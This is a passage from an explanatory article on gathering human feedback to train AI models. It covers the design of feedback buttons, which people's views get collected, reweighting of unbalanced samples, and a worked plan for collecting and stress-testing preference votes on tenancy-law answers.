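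A limit on votes per person works only if one person cannot open many accounts. With 100 accounts, the enthusiast could cast all 2,000 votes again. Huang and colleagues list defences for leaderboards, including authentication, limits on how fast people can vote, and detection of malicious votes. These make an attack harder, but their value in training is untested.

### What a feedback button can record

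A thumbs-down may mean that an answer was false or rude, or that the page froze. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to study how people understand such buttons. They inspected 40 products with AI features, had 24 eBay staff assess a selection of feedback tools, and tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. They did not train a model on the feedback.

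Eight of the 40 products had no way to give feedback on the AI feature. The others almost always invited complaints, but asked for praise less often or in less detail. Some sent the vote as soon as users clicked, before showing them how the company would use it. Many did not let users correct a mistaken click.

It was often unclear what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote referred to. Even when a page showed a single piece of AI-written text, participants disagreed on whether they were rating the text or the whole feature. When a feature produced both text and a list of products, some thought they were rating only the products. Training a model on these votes would treat them all as judgements of the same thing.

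Participants readily clicked a thumbs button when an answer was unhelpful, but some of those who had to report something harmful looked for a way to file a complaint instead, because a thumb did not seem serious enough. Thumbs ratings may therefore under-represent the worst answers.

Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which participants mostly preferred to stars or a flag, and placing them directly below the answer with a label that states what the user is rating. After clicking, users could optionally choose from a short list of reasons and add a comment. The researchers also recommend a separate way to report serious problems. These changes would give developers reasons as well as votes, and make accidental votes easier to undo. It is unknown whether they would lead to a better model, but the researchers cite a 2023 experiment by Xu and others in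 which a system learned more from feedback on particular parts of it than from feedback on its overall output.

### Whose feedback counts

Feedback buttons collect views only from people who use the product. In *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), written after a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, the computer scientist Jessica Dai considers several groups that might represent public opinion on AI. Users' conversations show what people do in real situations, but not why they do it or what happens afterwards. Paid participants can answer detailed questions in controlled conditions, but academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states and may affect who takes part. Opinion polls reach people outside both groups. In one set of results presented at the workshop, AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while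 a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

Another approach is to let anyone report a problem with an AI system already in use. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining these reports to evaluate the system. People who choose to report are no more typical than people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they can raise problems that a survey's designers did not think to ask about. The reports would reveal faults in a model rather than supply training labels.

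Representative recruitment selects raters to match a population. According to Frik and colleagues, the main lesson of PRISM's international sample is that average scores can conceal the preferences of minority groups. Like Community Alignment, PRISM makes disagreement visible, but a developer who averages all the votes will hide it again. Demographic balance also has limits, because personal traits explained little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings.

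Correcting an unbalanced sample afterwards can make training depend heavily on a few ratings. In the earlier example, the 10% of users who enjoy flattery give about 85% of the ratings. The developer could restore the balance by giving each rating from the other users 50 times as much weight. But 1,000 ratings weighted this way are only about as informative as 190 from a balanced sample, and a mistaken click by one of the other users also counts 50 times as much. Recruiting a balanced group from the start avoids this problem.

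### A plan for one contested subject

Suppose a developer wants to improve on the 40 comparisons about tenancy law and can afford 1,200 votes. The disagreement is about whether the model should explain the rule or send the user to a lawyer. The developer recruits 60 raters, who each cast 20 votes: 12 on prompts that nobody else sees, 4 on prompts from a shared pool of 20, 2 on repeats of their own earlier comparisons, and 2 on golden questions.

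| Step | Problem it addresses | Evidence from trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Housing lawyers remove answers that misstate the law | Factual errors that raters share | Indirect: curated data improved reward models |
| Recruit tenants and landlords of varied ages, incomes and regions | Unrepresentative raters | None, but reasonable |
| Check identities and allow 20 votes each | One person dominating | None, but reasonable |
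| Record the strength of each preference and allow ties | Forced or exaggerated choices | Direct: improved reward models in some tests |
| Collect one vote on each of 720 prompts | Too few situations | Indirect: worked for other kinds of label |
| Collect 12 votes on each of 20 shared prompts | Hidden disagreement | None, but reasonable |
| Repeat 120 comparisons | Unstable opinions | None, but reasonable |
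| Include 120 golden questions | Inattention | Indirect: filtering simulated users improved a language model |
| Run a removal test before training | Majorities that depend on a few people | None, but reasonable |

The repeats give an estimate of random error that agreement between raters cannot provide. If each vote has a chance f of being a slip, a person will contradict their earlier vote with probability 2f(1 − f). If 30 of the 120 repeats differ, or 25%, the implied slip rate is about 15%. Two raters with the same preferences would also disagree 25% of the time. If raters disagree on 45% of the shared comparisons, the excess suggests that they want different things or understand the question differently. The developer should ask some of them which it is before treating the minority's votes as noise.

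The removal test from the leaderboard studies can then show how secure the majority is. Excluding repeats and golden questions, there are 960 votes. Suppose none are ties and 528 (55%) favour the explanation, a lead of about three standard errors if the votes are independent. Reversing that majority would mean deleting 97 votes or flipping 49, which seems reassuring.

The developer should also try leaving out some raters, because each one cast 16 of these votes. If seven raters chose the explanation every time, removing their votes would change the result to 416 against 432. The majority could then depend on seven of the 60 raters, and it would be worth finding out what they have in common. Perhaps they all came from one recruitment agency, or had read an instruction that seemed to favour detail.

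Testing narrower topics may reveal weaker majorities. If 60 of the votes concern eviction and split 33 to 27, four changed votes would reverse the majority. The developer could buy more votes on eviction, but if opinion is that close, a larger sample will not produce a clear majority. Storing the split as a soft label, or training the model to explain the rule and also suggest a lawyer, would fit the evidence better than labeling one answer as preferred.

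These tests examine only the votes. To find out whether a few people can change the model, the developer has to train one version on all the data, one without the seven raters, and several that each leave out seven raters chosen at random. Each version then answers the same new questions about tenancy. If leaving out the original seven changes the answers much more than leaving out a random seven, the developer should collect more votes from other people before releasing the model.
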